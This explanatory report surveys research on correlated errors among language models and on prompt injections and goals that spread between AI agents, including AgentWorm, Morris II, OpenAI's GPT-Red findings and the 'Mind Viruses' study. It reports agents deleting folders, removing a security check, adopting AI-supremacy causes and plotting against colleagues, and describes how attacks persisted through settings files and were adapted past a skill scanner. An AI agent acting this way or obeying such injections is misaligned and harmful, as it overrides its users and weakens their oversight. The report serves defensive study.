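The term containing n shrinks as the firm adds models, but the other term stays the same, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, two models bring the variance down to 75% of a single model's, ten bring it to 55%, and no number of models can bring it below 50%. The formula covers only the scatter of the errors. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every model shares, such as overestimating sales by a tenth.

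### How much do models' errors overlap?

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had published any connection between the models.

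Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In the set of 71 models, sharing a company was associated with about two percentage points more agreement, and a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with more than five.

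Part of this overlap probably comes from the questions. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models, so we should expect models to share wrong answers more often than by chance. If the answer key contains mistakes, two good models will both give the true answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of the "errors" of better models, which could explain some of the link between overlap and accuracy. For the furniture firm, though, it doesn't matter much why two models give the same wrong answer to a tempting question, since real email contains tempting questions too.

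*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked at forecasts instead. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three companies, each estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78. If 0.77 is taken at face value, the formula above implies that averaging the three models leaves about 85% of one model's error variance.

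These correlations are hard to interpret because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If three forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors correlate perfectly even though none has made a mistake. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that figure comes from other research and may not be comparable.

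The same data contain better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes". The Metaculus crowd, which could follow the news, had about half the mean squared error of the best model, so bad luck can't explain all of the models' error. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters were already biased on much the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five topics). The models may have learned these biases from human writing, and if so, a human reviewer could share some of them.

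None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Their figures are too low for current models if errors have kept becoming more alike as models improved, but that trend may not have continued.

### When many firms rely on similar models

A shared model can make a group of firms worse off even when the model works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

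If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the second name on the shared list. If they rank candidates independently, it gets the first name on its own list, unless the other firm has already hired that person. The theorem assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. It also assumes that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately. Under these assumptions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

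To see why, suppose one firm uses the algorithm, and the algorithm improves from the human level until the other firm would do equally well with it or with its own human evaluator. That second firm is already worse off than if both firms used human evaluators, because its rival takes the best candidate more often. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms strictly prefer it, but both are still worse off than with human evaluators.

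This result applies only when decision-makers compete for something scarce, and it doesn't mean the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a related hiring market, where firms receive advice about candidates. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market, but leaves open how large the loss can be in other models of monoculture.

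The effect on individual applicants may be a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models' agreement about them may have been correct. But applying to more firms would do little to help an applicant whom the models misjudge.

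Financial markets are a harder case, because each trader's action changes the price that the others see. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated. The correlation was stronger for more capable pairs of models, and whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Even a very large mix of such models would keep about half of the unwanted variation, because the variance floor was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021.

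The link with capability rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so they are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. At most four of the pairs shared a company, which is too few to show that the company doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues, who studied many more models, found that it does. Both studies found that good models from different companies can be very alike, so someone who picks the two best models on the market may not get independent answers.

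Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one asset, with traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the asset's true value more closely when more of the traders were models. Agreement is useful when the models are right, but another version of the experiment misled them all in the same way. Each round, every model read the same eight pieces of commentary, which all claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. With only models in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the level with random traders alone.

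That commentary comes close to prompt injection, and it worked because everyone read it. Each run used a single model alongside the random traders, so the experiment can't show how much a mixture of models would have helped. A mixture probably wouldn't have helped much, since the commentary misled all three models tested this way. The market was also a simple simulation, with three to five repetitions of each setting, and real traders could notice the mispricing and bet against it.

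### Weaknesses that attackers can reuse

In each of these studies, every model received the same inputs, and nobody searched for the most damaging ones, although an attacker would. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an input designed to fool one image classifier often fools others, and in 2023 they showed that some attacks on language models also transfer between models. A transfer rate measures how widely a single attack works, but a real attacker can use several.

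*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a measure that allows for this. It is based on the smallest set of attacks that defeats a target share of the models in a pool, where a model counts as defeated if at least one of the attacks works on it. Systemic adversarial robustness is the number of attacks in that set divided by the number of models. If two attacks are enough to defeat all eight models in a pool, the score is 0.25. If every model needs its own attack, the score is 1. A low score means the models have weaknesses in common, even if each one is hard to attack.

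Finding the smallest set of attacks exactly is impractical for large models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They look for one attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The estimate can't be too low, but it can be too high, because a better search might find attacks that each defeat more models. A pool may therefore be more fragile than its score suggests.

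They first tried this on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Defeating pools that varied in architecture and training data took more attacks than defeating pools of near-copies. Then they trained 20 varied programs on the labels that one "teacher" program gave to 240,000 images, a method called distillation. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, but testing one program at a time would have missed the change, because attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before.

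Distillation is common among language models too. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the output of its R1 model, and independent developers have trained open models on text they attribute to Claude. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested two pools of such models on harmful requests that the models should refuse. They counted the attacks needed to defeat every model in a pool, first with the original models, then after training them on R1's output, and again after training them further on the output of Claude Opus 4.6.

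| Average number of attacks needed | Original models | After R1 | After R1 and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them versions of Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

As a group, the six models became almost twice as easy to defeat, and the more varied eight lost about 30% of their robustness. It isn't clear how much of this comes from sharing a teacher, because further training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse, whoever the teacher is. In a separate pool of ten small models, the group score fell by 15% while the models' individual robustness fell by only about 5%, so general weakening doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Comparing these pools with ones in which each model had a different teacher would help separate the two effects.

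The attackers in these tests could also examine the models' internals, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic cannot do. Getting a model to answer a harmful request is different from getting it to obey an instruction hidden in an email, so the numbers don't carry over directly to prompt injection. The tests do show that a list of suppliers is a poor guide to how different the models are. The furniture firm could buy one model from an American company and another from a Chinese one without knowing that the second had learned from the first.

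### When one model checks another

Many firms have one model check another's work because it is cheaper than having a person do it. Suppose the furniture firm's email assistant approves or refuses each refund request and gets 5% of them wrong. A second, equally accurate model decides each request separately, and a person reviews every case where the two disagree.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
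|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the models disagree | 9.5% | 4.75% |
| Wrong decisions on which they agree | 0.25% | 2.6% |

With correlated errors, ten times as many wrong decisions get through, while the person sees only half as many disagreements. A manager counting disagreements would think the assistants had improved. Gradient Institute, the Australian research institute behind Reid and colleagues' list of six failure modes, warns of this problem in its explainer *Scaling Sameness*. It advises treating unanimous agreement on unusual or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign.

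Kim and colleagues measured a related effect by using some models as judges of others. They treated each judge's own answers as correct and compared the resulting scores with the other models' true accuracy. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. Scores were especially inflated for some models from the same company as the judge. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

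The second effect matters when a firm uses a cheap model to supervise an expensive one, a natural way to save money. The cheap model then objects to some good decisions, and the firm may learn to ignore it. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers.

Deliberate attacks threaten this arrangement more than ordinary mistakes do. If the checker reads the customer's email as well as the assistant's decision, an attacker can target both models with the same message. The firm is safe only if no single message works on both, and the tests on distilled models suggest that messages that work on both are easier to find when the models were distilled from the same model.

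An ordinary program that refuses any refund larger than the original payment will sometimes be wrong too, but a persuasive email that misleads the models won't change its decision. Gradient Institute therefore recommends combining models with human review and fixed rules. Fixed rules are better at checking amounts than at judging whether a customer's complaint is reasonable, so they can't replace the second model everywhere.

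### What diversity can still do

Running the same model several times is the cheapest way to get more answers. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper from November, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) argue that whether this helps depends on where the mistake comes from. They consider several models that each make a yes-or-no decision and ask how to reduce the chance that all of them get the same case wrong.

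Some mistakes come from missing data. Suppose that one customer email in a thousand is of a rare type, such as an order from a school that pays through its local council, and that several models learn from the same 1,000 emails. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such email, in which case the models may all mishandle the next one, however many models there are. With 5,000 emails, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7%. If five models each learn from their own 1,000 emails, the chance that none of them has seen an example is also 0.7%, so the improvement comes from the extra data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance of joint failure.

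Other mistakes come from chance in the training procedure, for example from the random numbers it starts with. Training again on the same data can then help a great deal. The proof requires the procedure to be stable, in the sense that if it starts from the same random numbers but uses a fresh sample of data, it nearly always makes the same prediction about a given case. Let r be the largest chance that it doesn't, and q the chance that a single training run gets the case wrong, which must be below one half. Then, with probability at least 1 − √r over the choice of data, all k runs get it wrong with a probability of at most

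(2q + √r)ᵏ.

If q is 5% and r is 0.01%, then for at least 99% of samples, three runs all fail at most 0.13% of the time. Stability across samples helps diversity here because it means that most mistakes depend on the random numbers, and each run can easily draw new ones. However, procedures this stable need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues point out that dividing a larger dataset among the models usually works better for anyone who cares only about joint failure.

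Splitting a fixed amount of training data between two models can reduce the risk that both fail on the same input. In the simplest setting, where some rule available to the learner is perfectly accurate, two models trained on half the data each have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all of it and used twice. Each model may be less accurate on its own, so splitting the data suits decisions where one correct answer is enough to prevent the harm.

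These theorems cover simple classifiers that learn from scratch. Cohen and colleagues leave for future work both generative models and models that share pretrained components. The furniture firm is also in a weaker position than the learners in the theorems, because it buys its models ready-made and can't see their training data. It can ask the same model again, which may correct an unlucky choice of words but not a gap in what the model learned. Or it can add a model from another company. Doing so improved results in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models' failures were independent.

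The firm can measure how much a particular second model adds. It could collect 1,000 old invoices with known faults and have both models check them. If each model misses 50, both should miss the same two or three if their errors are independent, or about 26 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. One test would clearly show a difference that large. The test is much less useful against an attacker, who will look for inputs unlike anything in the firm's files.

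## How can an injected instruction pass from one program to the next?

An attacker who finds an input that works on one of the furniture firm's assistants normally has to get it to the others. If the injection is self-replicating, the models pass it on themselves. Researchers have built such injections since 2024, first in simplified simulations and then, in 2026, against an agent framework that tens of thousands of people use.

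### What a hop requires

An instruction passes from one agent to another only if its text reaches a model, the model follows it and includes it in its output, and another model reads that output. If any step fails, the instruction goes no further along that path.

Attackers can often reach a model easily, because many agents exist to read text from strangers. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2026. The flaws let an attacker hijack a company's agents through its web form for sales leads and steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had already fixed all three.

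Models ignore many of the instructions that reach them this way, so attackers have to be persuasive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means giving someone a plausible reason to do the wrong thing. Blunt orders to override earlier instructions are less effective.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. Instructions planted in tool output worked 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the attacks as a whole. Four of the six agents could each be taken outside their assigned role by at least one attack, despite safeguards in their system prompts. These rates describe one system, and another firm's agents could do much better or worse.

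The model's output then has to contain the instruction. A short summary of the supplier's email, for example, would probably leave out the request about dates. A self-replicating injection includes an instruction to copy the injected text into the output. A model that follows this instruction but refuses the others still passes the injection on.

Whether another model reads the output depends mostly on how people have connected the programs. No other model reads a reply that goes only to the employee who asked for it, but a note in a customer's file reaches every assistant that opens the file.

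The chance of a hop is the product of the chances of these steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose, as invented figures, that the text reaches the model 90% of the time, the model follows it 30% of the time, the output carries it on 50% of the time and another model reads that output 80% of the time. The instruction then makes one hop about 11% of the time and two in a row about 1% of the time. An experiment that delivers every message and gives every agent a reader will get higher numbers than this, even if it uses exactly the same models. (Whether an instruction dies out also depends on how many agents read each copy.)

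### What storage adds

An injection in an email normally lasts only for the session in which the assistant reads it, but it can return in a later session if the assistant saves the text. Some agents keep notes in a memory and look them up when they seem relevant. They also keep standing instructions in their settings, which they read at the start of every session.

An injected instruction in saved text has many chances to spread. If an agent has a 5% chance of passing it on in any one session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The two agents also don't need to be running at the same time, because the saved text can still be there when the second one starts.

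Storage can also give injected text more authority. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenClaw loads its settings files into the system prompt at the start of each session without checking who wrote them. If a sentence from a stranger's message is saved in one of these files, it later looks like an instruction from the owner. Training a model to rank the system prompt highest doesn't help, and may make the model more likely to obey the injected sentence.

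In each of 90 trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted an agent five times after an injection had entered its settings. The injection was still there after the fifth restart in every trial. On average, the agents carried out its harmful task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how it had first arrived. Restarting, the usual remedy for misbehaving software, therefore doesn't remove the injection. The owner has to find the text and delete it, and the agent can pick it up again from any neighbour that still has it.

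The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) describes work by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which files similar to OpenClaw's let ideas spread between agents, though this was closer to persuasion than to injection.

### Three simulations from 2024

*Agent Smith*, by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, simulated up to a million agents that could read both text and images. The agents chatted in random pairs, and each kept an album of images that it could show to later partners. Gu and colleagues put one specially altered image into a single agent's album. After about 30 rounds, nearly all the agents had picked up the image and were giving harmful answers.

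Several assumptions made this easy. Every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one worked on all. The researchers could use the model's internals when they designed the image. Agents were paired at random, so no group was cut off from the rest. The image also passed from album to album as an exact copy.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named their injection Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They built email assistants that saved incoming messages and looked up old ones when drafting replies. A message containing the injection could make an assistant send spam or leak personal data, and copy the injection into its outgoing email, which the recipient's assistant then saved. They tested the injection on ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro and LLaVA. It spread easily because the assistants saved messages automatically and sent replies without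 a person reading them first.

Zhang and colleagues criticise the Morris II worm for relying on simplified assistants and on strong assumptions about how those assistants work. They also point out that it never takes lasting control of an agent, since the injection has no effect once the assistant stops looking up the message that contains it. A revised version of the Morris II paper measured how the worm's performance changed with the number of hops, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in describing it as limited to a single hop.

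*Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, simulated groups of agents that used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and passed work to one another. An instruction that entered through one agent could travel through the group, even when the agents didn't share all of their messages. GPT-4o was not inherently safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it carried out the attack more competently once an injection took hold. The instruction spread easily because one agent's output went straight into the next agent's prompt without a program or person checking it.

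### AgentWorm

In all three simulations, the researchers built both the agents and the attack, so real software might behave differently. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by running AgentWorm against an unmodified version of OpenClaw from March 2026 with its default settings. Several copies of OpenClaw ran on one computer in an isolated private network. They shared no files and could communicate only through a relay that imitated an ordinary chat channel.

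The injection could reach a target through a web page, a skill or a direct message. It carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the host computer, wasting its computing resources or taking further commands from a remote server. Zhang and colleagues tested five models, running 50 trials for each combination of model, route and task, for a total of 2,250.

Each trial began with one agent that the researchers had infected. The agents then acted without human help, and the infected agent had up to three attempts to infect the target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the injection in its settings, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the injection in its answer to a routine request in a new channel. By this measure, 63% of the trials succeeded.

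| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Attacks through skills had the highest overall success rate, at 82%. Against GLM-5, 90% of them succeeded, while most attacks through web pages and messages failed. A skill is supposed to tell an agent how to do something, so instructions in one are less of a sign of an attack. However, the researchers pre-installed the skill packages, so the 82% doesn't account for the chance that the marketplace's malware scan would have caught a malicious skill first.

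Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across the five models, from 46% after one attempt to 63% after the later ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 54% to 78%, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that the infected agent needed only simple repetition, not a cleverer approach. GLM-5 gained only eight percentage points.

The 63% probably understates how readily the injection spread in these tests, because a trial counted as a failure if the target refused the harmful task, even if it passed the injection on. The targets passed it on in about 73% of trials. The gap was largest for Kimi-K2.5, which passed the injection on in 55% of trials and completed the whole cycle in 40%. It often saved the injection but then blocked the harmful command after the restart. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. Their owners would see nothing wrong unless they read the settings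 or noticed what the agents were sending to others.

The route mattered more overall, but the harmful task also affected the success rate, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depended entirely on the route. Across all models, the rate was 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for taking remote orders. The differences within a single model could be much larger. When GLM-5 received the injection by direct message, the rate was 62% for collecting information and 16% for taking remote orders.

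### Why copying errors weakened the chain

To see how far the injection could travel, Zhang and colleagues set up 90 chains of agents, 30 for each route, and followed each for up to five hops. They appear to have used MiniMax-M2.5 throughout, since it was their default model. The results can therefore be compared with the single-target trials on the same model.

| Route | Target passed it on, single trials | Success per hop, chains | Average length of chain |
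|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 87% | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Skill | 97% | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Direct message | 99% | 74% | 3.0 hops |

Direct messages worked best in the single trials and worst in the chains. When an agent spreads the injection through a web page or a skill, it only has to tell the next agent where to find it, so every agent in the chain receives the same text. In a direct message, the model has to write the instruction out again, and because models tend to paraphrase, each copy can differ a little from the one before. Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction became vaguer and less authoritative from hop to hop, until an agent no longer treated it as mandatory.

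The success rate barely changed on the two routes that didn't involve rewriting, which supports their explanation, though only indirectly. A more direct test would give some agents in a chain a fresh copy of the original message and see whether the success rate recovered.

Copying errors would matter less for an instruction short and simple enough to survive rewording, such as the supplier's request about dates. Better models may also copy more accurately, which would make them more useful but would help injections spread. Exact copies also have a drawback for the attacker. A web page or a skill is stored in one place, so whoever runs the site or the marketplace can remove it. Chains that depend on it should then stop growing, although agents that have already saved the injection stay infected.

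The experiment was designed to stop each chain after five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, so most of them must have reached the limit, and they might well have gone further without it.

### A second framework, and the limits of the test

Zhang and colleagues also tried AgentWorm on Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed independently, to test whether the attack worked only because of a bug in OpenClaw that its developers could fix. Unlike OpenClaw, Hermes scans skills for suspicious commands before installing them and loads only a short description of each skill at the start of a session, fetching the rest when the agent needs it.

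The scanner blocked the original attack every time. After the researchers adapted the attack to get past the scanner, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for skills on OpenClaw with the same model. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 45% to 70%. The drop suggests that the extra barriers helped, but they didn't come close to stopping an attacker who knew about them.

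The Hermes test makes it unlikely that a single bug in OpenClaw explains the results. But it is a fairly weak test of whether agents in general are vulnerable, because Hermes shares several features with OpenClaw. It also loads settings files that the agent can change, can install skills from the same marketplace, and has a tool for migrating from OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with MiniMax-M2.5, the model that had been easiest to infect. An agent that can't edit its own settings would be a harder target. When Zhang and colleagues tested defences, one isolation setting that OpenClaw already offers broke the infection cycle every time.

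The researchers expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly than in their tests. A real chat channel is full of other messages that compete for the model's attention, and a person might notice when one agent sends another an instruction to change its settings. Some owners restrict what their agents can do, and some messaging platforms would cut the message short or filter it. But the researchers used fixed wording and didn't search for the most effective version, as a determined attacker would.

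### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

None of AgentWorm's five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, published on 25 September 2026, fills part of that gap.

OpenAI had trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, so that later ones could learn to resist. It reports using as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs (the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text). According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI found the self-replicating injections in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It had added a goal to the usual ones, requiring attacks to also make the target repeat the injection where others could see it.

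OpenAI tested injections through email, files and the workplace chat service Slack. CBINEWS reports that the attacker and the target were both based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file tests. In a Slack test, the target was GPT-5.5, and the attack came from another copy of GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Cross adds that the injections could copy themselves through comments in computer code.

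In the simplest example, an agent replied to an email and included the email's injection in its reply. In more harmful examples, one agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the injection into a file, and another removed a security check from a software build script. The tools in all these examples were simulated.

As Cross points out, these examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents. CBINEWS describes the Slack attack as "multi-hop", which could mislead, because the hops were messages that a single agent read one after another, each leading it further from its user's request. In OpenAI's examples, the agent produced the text that a second agent would have to read for the injection to spread, but no second agent read it.

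OpenAI found no sign of such an attack outside training and evaluation. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI can only report the cases it has noticed, and it would mostly be unable to observe agents that use other companies' models.

The report suggests that AgentWorm is a problem for careful developers too. GPT-5.5 is newer and better defended than the models of 2024, but it still copied the injection. The examples don't show how often this happens, because GPT-Red makes so many attempts that it can find a successful attack even on a model that resists nearly all of them. OpenAI now also trains its models against self-replication, so its later models may be harder to infect.

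### The reports about MCP and A2A

A week and a half later, news reports appeared to describe injected instructions spreading between agents in real products. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (roughly, "AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through trusted MCP links"), covered work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher. The article describes how a malicious instruction can enter one component and then reach an agent as an ordinary request from a trusted component. The receiving agent may check that request less carefully than it would a message from outside.

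An injected instruction could plausibly pass from one program to the next by crossing between connection protocols. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, starts from the premise that firms often run several of these protocols side by side, although the designers of each one assumed it would operate alone. An attacker could get in through one protocol and use the trust between components to reach something that only another protocol offers. The preprint describes three scenarios. In the first, an attacker moves from MCP to A2A by exploiting trust that one agent passes on to another. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A to use MCP tools. In the third, a chain of prompt injections lets text from one protocol influence what an agent does in the other.

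The scenarios describe how an attack could work, and they are not measurements of how often it does. What was new in October was a set of repairs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a flaw that Mohiuddin had found in their MCP servers. (An MCP server is the program that gives agents access to a tool or a set of data.)

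The flaw is an old one called server-side request forgery. The server accepts an address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. Someone who controls the agent can then use the server to reach internal systems that are closed to outsiders. Google's version of the flaw had a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, while Mohiuddin rated JPMorgan's as medium.

None of these repairs involved an instruction that copies itself. All of them were to MCP servers, so they provide no evidence about spread over A2A. The flaw would make a successful injection more damaging, because an agent that has followed one could reach more of the firm's systems, but the agent wouldn't be more likely to pass the injection on. The headline about agents infecting each other therefore goes well beyond what the repairs establish.

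Mohiuddin draws a different and better-supported conclusion from them. In May he predicted that if the problem was structural, teams with no code or owner in common would all make the same mistake, and five of them did. This resembles the shared bugs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and points to a common-cause failure more than contagion. But five confirmed cases can't show how common the flaw is without a count of the servers he checked and found to be sound. JPMorgan's case also looks partly like an oversight, since only one of its two tools for fetching content checked addresses against an approved list.

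### How the studies compare

| Study | Setting | Hops between agents | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Smith* | Simulated chats among up to a million agents | Many | LLaVA-1.5 |
| Morris II | Email assistants built for the test | One or more | ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro, LLaVA |
| *Prompt Infection* | Simulated groups of agents | Several | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| AgentWorm | Unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network | Up to five | Five models in use in early 2026 |
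| OpenAI's report | Simulated tools in training and evaluation | None | Versions of GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 |
| *Protocol Pivoting* | Scenarios | None measured | None named |

*Agent Smith* showed the widest spread, reaching a million agents, but its setting was the least realistic. The agents were identical and mixed at random, and the model it used is now very old. The result is best read as a demonstration of how far an attack can spread when all agents share a weakness and nothing blocks it.

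AgentWorm is the strongest evidence that an injection can make several hops in software people actually use. The researchers controlled the network and the timing, but they didn't write the agent or change its settings. OpenAI's examples involve newer models but are weaker evidence in every other respect, since they include no complete hop and no success rate. Together, the two sources make it likely that a self-replicating injection could travel some distance through real agents in 2026, but they don't provide a good estimate of how far.

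The biggest difference between these tests and the furniture firm may be that the firm's programs are more varied. AgentWorm's agents were all copies of OpenClaw, and if its chains did run on MiniMax-M2.5 alone, every agent in them was also equally easy to infect. The firm's three assistants do different jobs and may run on different models. AgentWorm succeeded by direct message in 96% of trials against MiniMax-M2.5 but only 31% against Kimi-K2.5, so a few agents running a more resistant model could stop many chains early. That protection would be much weaker against a malicious skill, which succeeded more than half the time even on Kimi-K2.5.

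## Can goals and errors spread between agents through ordinary messages?

A self-replicating prompt injection works because a model treats untrusted text as an instruction. Agents can also pass goals and errors to each other without that mistake, because acting on each other's messages is part of their job.

At the furniture firm, goals and errors could spread in three ways. A supplier's agent might persuade the email assistant that the firm should sell only recycled wood, and the email assistant might then urge the other assistants to adopt this goal. The email assistant might also stop halfway through a refund that nobody approved, and the database assistant might take over the plan and finish it. Finally, the email assistant might misread an order for 10 desks as 100, and the database assistant might record the mistake as a fact. None of these messages contains a hidden command, so a filter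 that looks for hidden commands would not catch them.

### Goals that agents persuade each other to adopt

The most detailed evidence on goals comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), the Anthropic and EPFL study mentioned earlier. Six coding agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One agent's system prompt gave it a cause and a strong urge to spread that cause, and the agent could only message the others. Some causes were fairly harmless (the welfare of whales or of AI systems) and some were harmful (the supremacy of AI over humans, or of one country over the rest). An automated search had already tried many wordings and kept those that spread best, so the tests show what a well-prepared attempt can do, not how often agents take up causes by themselves.

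It is hard to tell whether an agent has adopted a goal or is just being polite. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked each agent's memory file for evidence. At the end, they warned the agents that their conversations were about to disappear and gave them one last turn to write to their files. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the cause. This test is strict, but it misses agents that adopt a cause but don't take notes. DeepSeek V3.2 counted as uninfected by the AI-welfare cause mainly because it didn't write to its file.

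With that exception, the harmless causes spread on every model. The AI-supremacy cause spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmful goals probably spread less because a model has to go against its safety training to adopt one. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that this is essentially a jailbreak (getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse), so better defences against jailbreaks should also help stop harmful goals from spreading.

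The infected agents went beyond writing about their causes. In one run, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 started a whale-translation project and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In the AI-supremacy runs, agents using Gemini 3 Flash often plotted against colleagues that hadn't converted, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

The causes spread much less when the infected agent could message only one colleague, which could then message the other four. They usually failed at the second hop. When the first agent could message everyone, it did much of the persuading itself and could continue throughout the run. In the two-hop network, the newly persuaded colleague had to persuade the others, though it had started the day with a different job. The search had also selected wordings that worked in the fully connected team, so ones selected for two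 hops might have spread better.

### What happens to a goal after ten retellings

Agents that belong to strangers may meet only briefly. To study such meetings, Papadopoulos and colleagues paired an infected agent with a fresh one, let them exchange messages, and then erased the conversation so that only the agents' files remained. As in OpenClaw, one of these files was part of the system prompt. Newly infected agents then met other fresh agents, for up to ten hops.

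The causes from the coding team did poorly under these conditions, and the researchers had to search again for wordings that worked in the chain. Even then, many causes changed as they passed from agent to agent. An argument for American dominance turned into a document about how much the agents depended on Linux. A cause about AI rights became only a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind. These diluted versions still infected new agents about as often as the originals.

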